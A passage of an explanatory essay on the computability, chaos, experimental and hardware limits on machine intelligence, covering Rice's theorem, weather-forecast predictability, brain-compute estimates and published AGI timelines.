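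The same trick works on people. Suppose G sends its question to a mathematician named Alice and runs forever if she replies "always stops". If Alice is never wrong, she has to abstain, while a colleague who trusts her can prove that G stops. By this definition, Alice does not reason at a human level. A second machine programmed to assume that the first is never wrong could also solve the problem that the first could not, so the limit comes from being asked about one's own answer and applies to both people and machines.

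Panigrahy and Sharan say their aim differs from Penrose's, and they do not claim to separate people from all AI systems. Their result matters for safety because developers may want a system whose answers users can always rely on. They also prove a similar limit for systems that attach accurate probabilities to their answers.

Turing saw that such theorems assume a machine that makes no mistakes. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) quotes his 1947 remark that they do not limit the intelligence of a machine that "makes no pretence at infallibility". Working mathematicians don't claim to be infallible either, and a machine that was right as often as they are would be extremely useful.

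### Certifying that a machine is intelligent

Other theorems concern the person judging whether a machine has general capability. Rice's theorem (1953) covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

A short argument shows how this applies to intelligence:

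1. Take a program, M, that meets whatever standard of intelligence we choose, and any other program, P.
2. Write a new program that runs P first and ignores its output. If P stops, the new program then does exactly what M does.
3. If P stops, the new program is as intelligent as M, after a delay. If P runs forever, the new program never responds to anything.
4. A procedure that could certify intelligence for every program could therefore determine whether P stops, which is the halting problem.

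Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses Rice's theorem to argue that no computable procedure can certify general intelligence, even one that the machine applies to itself. But Majumdar's definition gives the machine limited time for each task, which makes the use of Rice's theorem doubtful. If a program has to respond within an hour, an examiner can run it for an hour and see what it does. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also concludes that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether a procedure could identify intelligent, moral or safely contained machines.

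Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that although no procedure can check all systems, an examiner can in principle check a fixed, finite one completely. In practice, the check could take far too long. For example, a chatbot that accepts 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible inputs of that length.

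These limits do not prevent anyone from building an intelligent machine. A builder needs only one program that works, not a procedure that judges every program correctly. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly, but programmers write sorting programs every day and can prove that many of them are correct.

Testers can also learn a lot without certainty. If a machine passes 300 tasks chosen at random, they can be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of tasks from the same source, because a machine with a 1% failure rate would have a 5% chance of passing all 300. They learn nothing from this about tasks of a different kind. Driving examiners have the same problem, since a learner who passes on a dry afternoon in town may crash on an icy motorway.

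Majumdar proves that if the examiner may choose any mixture of tasks, a machine's worst average score is its score on its single worst task, because the mixture can consist of that task alone. A person who speaks no Tamil would fail an exam entirely on Tamil poetry. Majumdar accepts that people are not general in this sense either. A claim that a machine has general capability therefore has to specify the tasks, and "the tasks that people do" is a reasonable, if vague, place to start.

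Majumdar also argues that a machine cannot improve itself by a method that requires it to certify its own generality. It could still test modified versions of itself and keep the changes that help, which is how people improve most things. Doing this without a certificate is riskier.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

Chaos limits what anyone can know about the future, however intelligent they are. Suppose that the errors in a forecast double every T days, and that the forecast becomes useless when they reach a size E. If the error in measuring the starting state is e, the forecast lasts for

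T × log₂(E/e) days.

Measuring ten times more precisely divides e by 10. This adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings, however good the measurements already were.

In 1966 a group led by Jule Charney reported that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled in five days. If the starting errors are a seventh of the size that makes a forecast useless, the forecast lasts about two weeks:

| Measurement of the starting state | Doublings before the forecast is useless | Length of forecast |
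|---|---|---|
| As now | 2.8 | 14 days |
| 10 times better | 6.1 | 31 days |
| 100 times better | 9.5 | 47 days |
| 1,000 times better | 12.8 | 64 days |

A forecast for a year ahead would need 73 doublings, and so measurements about 10²¹ times better than now. More intelligence would not help much, because although a brilliant forecaster might design better instruments, each tenfold improvement in measurement would add the same 17 days to the forecast.

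Better measurements would probably extend real weather forecasts by less than the table shows, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large ones. Each tenfold improvement might then add less time than the one before. If the first added five days and each later one added half as much as the one before, no amount of precision would add more than ten days in total. Meteorologists have long suspected a fixed limit of this kind. In 2019 a group led by Fuqing Zhang estimated that reducing starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics only to about 15 days.

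### What learned weather models have changed

Traditional weather forecasts solve physical equations for the movement of air, heat and water. Since about 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have matched or beaten them at many tasks without solving those equations. In December 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its GenCast model was more accurate than the leading traditional system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures, for forecasts of up to 15 days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that system, put its own learned model into daily use in February 2025. The centre reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures, using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

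Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used a learned model to test the two-week limit. Their model was a small version of DeepMind's GraphCast, which takes two snapshots of the world's weather, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. They ran a forecast, compared it with what had happened, and traced the errors back through the network to find which changes to the starting state would reduce them. After many rounds, they had a starting state that produced a much better forecast.

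The test covered 732 starting times in 2020. Ten days ahead, the average squared error fell by 86%, so the typical error fell by about 63%. The squared error fell by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, fitted over 32 days, some skill remained at 33 days, and the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days. A fitted forecast for 15 days ahead was about as accurate as an ordinary one for five days ahead.

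Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting states required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim say the result shows that such starting states exist, but they leave open whether anyone could find them in time. Each starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it was fitted to, so it can't simply be a stored copy of that weather.

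The improved starting states might, however, compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to another learned model, Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in its errors was only 21%, at four days ahead. GraphCast's grid points were about 110 kilometres apart at the equator, too far apart to represent the small features whose fast-growing errors are thought to cause the limit. So the study is good evidence that forecasts of large weather patterns can improve, but weaker evidence that the atmosphere's limit is beyond 30 days. Earlier estimates that Vonich and Hakim cite range from about two weeks to 23 days, with the longest for averages over many forecasts. All of these are estimates from models and can change, unlike the halting theorem.

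The weather is therefore a complex, chaotic system that people predict usefully without an exact model. This supports Rapaport's point that a model may not have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that air, unlike investors, does not respond to forecasts, and that the physics of weather stays the same. The networks also learned from records that meteorologists had reconstructed using physical models. But the networks still learned to make better forecasts, even though those models were approximate too.

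### Experiment and waiting

Even a machine far more capable than any person could not answer some questions by thinking. No program can settle every mathematical question, and no realistic measurements would let the machine predict which towns will have thunderstorms on a given afternoon next year. It would have to leave some problems unsolved and wait to see how some events turned out.

A machine would also have to experiment. A chemist's calculations may suggest that a drug will block a certain protein, but they do not yet reveal everything the drug will do in a body. Finding out whether it helps patients live five years longer takes at least five years. A machine could choose better drugs to test, run many trials at once and look for early signs of success, but it could not shorten that wait.

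Suppose a research project takes ten years, with six spent on ideas, design and analysis and four on experiments that nobody can shorten. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would finish in four years, two and a half times as fast. To finish sooner, it would have to replace some experiments with simulations or need fewer of them. AlphaFold has already reduced the need for experiments on many proteins whose shapes used to take months of laboratory work to determine.

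Waiting is often less of a handicap than it sounds, because acting well does not always require a long forecast. Someone balancing a broom on their palm can't predict where it will be in a minute, but they can watch it and keep moving their hand. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system close to a chosen path. The system's sensitivity to small changes makes it easier to steer, even though it also ruins predictions. A machine that measured and reacted faster than a person could do this better, although neither could foresee the system's distant future. Simon made a similar point about investors and politicians, and most people get by in much the same way.

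### Why the limits do not stop at the human level

A shared limit can prevent machines from outperforming people. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so no machine will ever beat a careful adult. The same is true of any task that people already do as well as it can be done. The limits on mathematics and prediction would have this effect only if people had already reached them.

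The theorems that limit what can be computed or proved in mathematics don't imply that machines must stop where people have. No program can compute every value of the Busy Beaver function, which gives the most steps a Turing machine with n states can run before it stops. Mathematicians had established the first four values by 1983, and an online group established the fifth in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can't settle the value for 745 states, so people and machines that rely on those axioms will get stuck there, if not earlier. Machines might never get much further in practice, because each new value is vastly harder to establish than the last, but people would face the same difficulty.

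Fox recalls past claims, since proved false, that no machine would ever invent a logical proof or beat a top professional at Go. He thinks only two such claims are nearly certain to last: that no machine will break the laws of physics, and that none will compute a function that no Turing machine can. If the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, both limits also apply to people.

People and machines can perform very differently under the same limit, as weather forecasting shows. In 1922 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published a six-hour forecast for part of Europe that he had worked out by hand from the physical equations. The calculation took about six weeks and predicted that the air pressure would rise by 145 millibars, but the pressure hardly changed. GraphCast can produce a ten-day forecast for the whole world in under a minute.

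## What the arguments do to timelines

Even if no known limit stops machines at the human level, the sceptics' arguments may change estimates of when machines will reach it. Forecasters call such an estimate a timeline and usually give it as a probability for each year. A limit on computing could change a timeline by adding a chance that the capability never arrives, by increasing the computation it requires, or by delaying its effects after it arrives.

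### How forecasters make timelines

The simplest method is to extend a trend. The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, originally relied on METR's time horizons. Its forecasters guessed how long a task AI would have to manage before a leading company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write code. They then estimated when models would get that far. The resulting date depends heavily on the guess. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required length from three years of human work to one because a new model impressed him. If task lengths double every four months, that change brings the date forward by about six months.

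In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which task length is enough, or whether any finite length is. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", how much faster AI makes a company's programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and they assume that this gain keeps doubling at a steady rate.

Other forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train a machine that matches people, and when developers will be able to afford it. They usually count effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by a factor for better software. If new methods need only a third as much computation to train an equally good model, the same chips provide three times the effective compute. In surveys, experts give their own judgement and may use any method to reach it.

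The most dramatic forecasts come from models in which AI speeds up AI research. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, start from a standard equation for the quality of AI software, A:

A′ = cA^(1+ε).

If ε is positive, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. With ε = 0.39, which Li and colleagues use for illustration, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 3.9 months, infinitely many doublings fit into about 17 months. The model must break down before then, and ε might not be positive. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by the research group Epoch AI, existing estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for this acceleration.

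### The main timelines in late 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and on a guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From these they inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

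This forecast relies heavily on one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. But Lifland and colleagues get similar dates without that estimate. They get mid-2028 by extrapolating programmers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and late 2027 by extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does.

Surveyed experts expect general machine capability much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a panel in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting world events, gave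 a median date of 2047.

Some forecasts are hard to score. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, as Lee (2026) points out in a Korean article, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |
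| Lifland and colleagues | AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI: beats 90% of professionals at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| *State of AI Report 2026* | AGI, undefined | 2027 |

The date forecast in the survey is probably too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The survey panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

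These forecasts differ by more than 20 years, and doubts about computability explain little of the gap. The survey's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving. The survey also leaves out physical work, so someone who thinks machines will never match a plumber could accept its forecast.

### A chance that the capability never arrives

Let q be the probability that machines never reach the capability, and let F(T) be the probability that they reach it by year T if they ever do. The probability that they reach it by year T is then

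(1 − q)F(T).

The survey's dates can serve as F, assuming that machines will reach AGI by 2100 if they ever can. Someone who is 95% confident that a computer can simulate a brain, and has no other doubts, would set q at no more than 0.05. A committed but open-minded sceptic might choose 0.5.

| Year | F(T) | q = 0.05 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| 2050 | 50% | 47.5% | 25% |
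| 2065 | 75% | 71.3% | 37.5% |
| 2100 | 100% | 95% | 50% |

If q is 0.05, the year in which the probability passes 50% moves from 2050 to about 2052. If q is 0.5, the probability does not reach 50% until 2100. But a higher q gives the sceptic no reason to expect the capability later if it does come, because it lowers the probability of arrival in every year by the same proportion. The chance of arrival in 2030 relative to 2060, for example, stays the same.

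The same calculation applies to the shorter timeline. If the chance of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028 would otherwise be 50%, a q of 0.5 reduces it to 25%. Someone who thinks the sceptics are as likely to be right as wrong would still have to take that 25% chance seriously.

We should not apply q to a published figure that already accounts for it. The surveyed experts' figure was 80%, and the remaining 20% includes whatever chance they gave to AGI never arriving, to its arriving after 2100, and to the panel failing to agree.

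Evidence should change q. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds that the limit is real are the old odds, q/(1 − q), multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the limit is real and divided by its probability if there is no limit. Suppose a sceptic predicts that machines will never do a certain task. The chance that machines do it by some date might be 50% if there is no limit and 10% if the limit is real, because the sceptic may have chosen the wrong task. If machines do it by that date, the odds fall to a fifth of what they were, so a q of 0.5 becomes 0.17 and a q of 0.05 becomes 0.01.

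How far a success lowers q depends on why someone doubted machines. The proofs of 2026 should greatly lower a q based on the idea that hard mathematics requires noncomputable understanding. Landgrebe and Smith's argument about an open and changing world allows for machines that are good at mathematics, so the proofs should hardly lower a q based on it. If the proofs had a 45% chance of happening if that argument is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong, a q of 0.5 would fall only to 0.47. The proofs are also not independent evidence, because once a model can prove one famous conjecture, further proofs are much less surprising.

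As years pass without machines reaching the capability, q should rise, and by more for people with short timelines. Suppose someone starts with a q of 0.05 and is 80% confident that machines will reach the capability by 2030 if they ever do. If 2030 passes without it, their q should rise to about 0.21. Someone who starts with the same q but uses the survey's dates would reach only about 0.17 by 2065, if machines still lacked the capability.

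### How much computation a brain does

A limit might also mean that machines need more computation than forecasters assume. For instance, if neurons do more than simple models suggest, matching them could take a thousand times as many operations.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) is the most careful attempt to estimate this quantity. Its estimates are in FLOP/s, the number of additions, multiplications or similar operations per second. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives roughly 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. If reproducing the effect of each spike takes 1 to 100 operations, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

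Carlsmith also derived an upper limit from the brain's energy use. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain does at most that many operations per second. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive, but thought it less than 10% likely that matching the brain's performance requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, and more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough.

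By Carlsmith's estimates, developers already have enough hardware to match the human brain. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. In theory, it could match 1.5 million brains at Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, or one brain at the upper figure of 10²¹. Limits on memory and communication between chips would lower these numbers. The estimates also assume that somebody has the right software, which may be very hard to create.

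### How Cotra's forecast has fared

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, used such figures in 2020 to forecast when developers could afford to train a machine that matched people. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system, and Cotra estimated the amount needed in several ways. Some estimates started from the brain's operations per second and the length of the tasks a machine would have to learn. Another counted the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history. Weighting the estimates together gave a median date in the early 2050s.

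Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's forecast with what has happened since. Cotra predicted the growth in spending on chips quite well, but expected software efficiency to grow about 1.3-fold a year, when it grew about 3-fold. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. If training a generally capable machine takes a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, developers would have enough in about 22 years at the predicted rate and 12 at the actual rate. Using the actual rate in a 2023 version of the model, which also accounts for AI speeding up research, moves the forecast date from 2043 to 2030.

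*Astral Codex Ten* concludes that the method was sound but one badly estimated number made its forecast wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the computing requirement was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can settle this until a machine reaches the capability and we know how much computation it took. But the growth rate was definitely wrong, and that error alone is enough to move the forecast date by a decade or more.

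### How long a thousandfold increase takes

If the requirement is k times larger than expected and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the delay is

log k / log g years.

Effective compute takes about five years to increase a thousandfold if it grows fourfold a year, and three years if it grows tenfold a year. The present rate is probably higher. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for software improvements, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Multiplying the two estimates gives growth in effective compute of about fiftyfold a year.

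| Growth in effective compute per year | Where the figure comes from | Delay from a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | Cotra's expectation in 2020 | 5.4 years |
| 10-fold | Fivefold for chips, twofold for software | 3.0 years |
| 10.7-fold | Astral Codex Ten | 2.9 years |
| 50-fold | Fivefold for chips, tenfold for software | 1.8 years |
| 250-fold | Fivefold for chips, fiftyfold for software | 1.3 years |

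The evidence for the fastest rates of software progress is weak. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found that the computation needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. But reproducing an existing ability with less computation is easier than reaching a new one. Epoch AI also warns that much of the measured progress in software may come from better data, or from a few methods that help more in larger training runs. If the growth in chips slowed, software progress would probably slow too.

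A delay of two to five years matters to someone who expects general capability in 2028, but much less to someone who expects it in 2050. Even Carlsmith's range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, spans only four years of growth at tenfold a year. A requirement that grows exponentially would be very different. If thinking depended on large quantum states that a computer had to simulate exactly, each extra qubit would double the memory required, so ten times the memory would allow only three more qubits. A sceptic who believes this should include it in q, because waiting for more ordinary chips would not help.

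### Whether anyone has to copy a brain

The brain's complexity delays general machine capability only if machines have to reproduce its details. The leading companies train networks on data, without trying to reproduce those details, and measure what the networks can do. The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on those measurements. If biologists discovered that each neuron does a thousand times more computation than they thought, METR's time horizons would not change. The discovery would matter to someone who uses the brain to estimate how much computation machines need for the abilities they still lack, but it would be weak evidence, because AI systems already do many things very differently from the brain.

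Limits on computing physical systems would matter most to timelines if training neural networks stopped working and researchers had to copy brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how far researchers are from doing so. To emulate a brain's inner workings, they have to map its wiring, record its activity and combine the two in a working model. The table gives the report's figures, except for the fly's wiring map, which is from September 2026, and the numbers of neurons, which are approximate.

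| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All, in about ten animals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | All imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 170,000 | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% | Tiny samples |

Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord the largest brain map to date. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons. Mapping costs have fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm to about $100 for recent zebrafish, but at that price mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. AI is making the work cheaper. Researchers reported in 2025 that one system sped up the correction of errors in wiring maps 84-fold.

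A wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain, because it does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly, controlled by a model of 139,255 real neurons, that walks and grooms itself in a virtual world. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the model cannot learn. Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to include the growth and loss of connections, so the fly is not an emulation by their standard.

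These problems come from a lack of data, which more computing power would not solve. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. One modern chip can provide that, although the one to two terabytes of memory needed would take several. They expect recording from every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future, and suggest studying small animals to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

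Scientists at Stanford University plan instead to collect brain data for five years and train a "digital twin" of the human brain on it, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or would be useful. Someone who thinks general capability requires a faithful copy of a human brain should therefore expect that capability much later than any of the main timelines predict. The delay would come mostly from microscopy and brain recording, and a thousandfold change in the computing requirement would make little difference.

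### Slow effects from fast machines

Chaos and the need for experiments limit what a capable machine can achieve in a given time. They mostly affect when its work changes the world, not when it becomes capable. Clinical trials would still take years, and hospitals and regulators would still take time to change. Two people who agree on when AGI will arrive could therefore disagree by decades about when most diseases will have a cure.

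Large effects can also come before general capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture has. Their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

A delay can slow the growth of capability itself if AI has to wait before it can improve AI. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it in research. In their model, any delay prevents infinite progress in a finite time, but growth is still faster than exponential. With their illustrative numbers, once quality reaches 100 times its starting level, it rises to about 600 times after one more delay period and about 7,000 times after another. If the delay is a month, a forecaster would hardly notice the difference from growth without a delay.

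Training runs can delay progress because some software improvements help little in a small run but a lot in a large one. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might therefore run out of useful ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this makes runaway progress less likely. But Davidson thinks companies probably measure their progress every few months, and that their training runs grow too little in that time for larger runs to explain much of the progress. If so, most of the progress they measure would continue without more chips. Companies have not published the data needed to settle this.

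### Chips and energy

Supplies of chips and electricity are physical limits too, and they affect dates more directly than anything about computability. The computation used in the largest training runs is growing fivefold a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Training runs can't keep growing faster than the chip supply for long. If the largest run now used 5% of the world's AI computing power, its share would double each year and reach 100% in a little over four years.

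Training compute has been able to grow faster than chip production because most AI chips do other work, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains. Once the top companies have taken over many of those chips, growth in their compute will depend on total production. If their compute then grew 2.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, a thousandfold combined increase would take 3.4 years. If software stopped improving, it would take 7.5 years.

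Faster production would be extremely expensive. Companies already invest nearly $1 trillion a year in AI, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as it did the year before. For total production to grow fivefold a year, spending would have to more than triple each year, reaching about $38 trillion after three years, or nearly a third of the world's economic output. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of power also takes about two years to build, so most of the large ones that will open in 2028 are already under construction or soon will be.

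Running AI is less of a problem. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Energy would soon limit computing if chips did not become more efficient. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 1.5 million of them use about a gigawatt. A thousand times that much computing at the same efficiency would take more than a quarter of the world's electricity.

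Landauer's principle limits the energy efficiency of ordinary computers, and present chips are far from that limit. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. This comparison overstates the room for improvement, because one operation on ordinary hardware erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the gap is a factor of 240,000.

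Engineers will probably meet other obstacles first, because signals lose energy in a chip's wires and transistors leak current. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that chips of the present kind could become only about 200 times more efficient. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, that would take about 16 years. Analog or reversible designs might then go further. A brain, if it does 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts, is about 35 times as efficient as an H100, so digital chips could overtake it even under the more pessimistic estimate.
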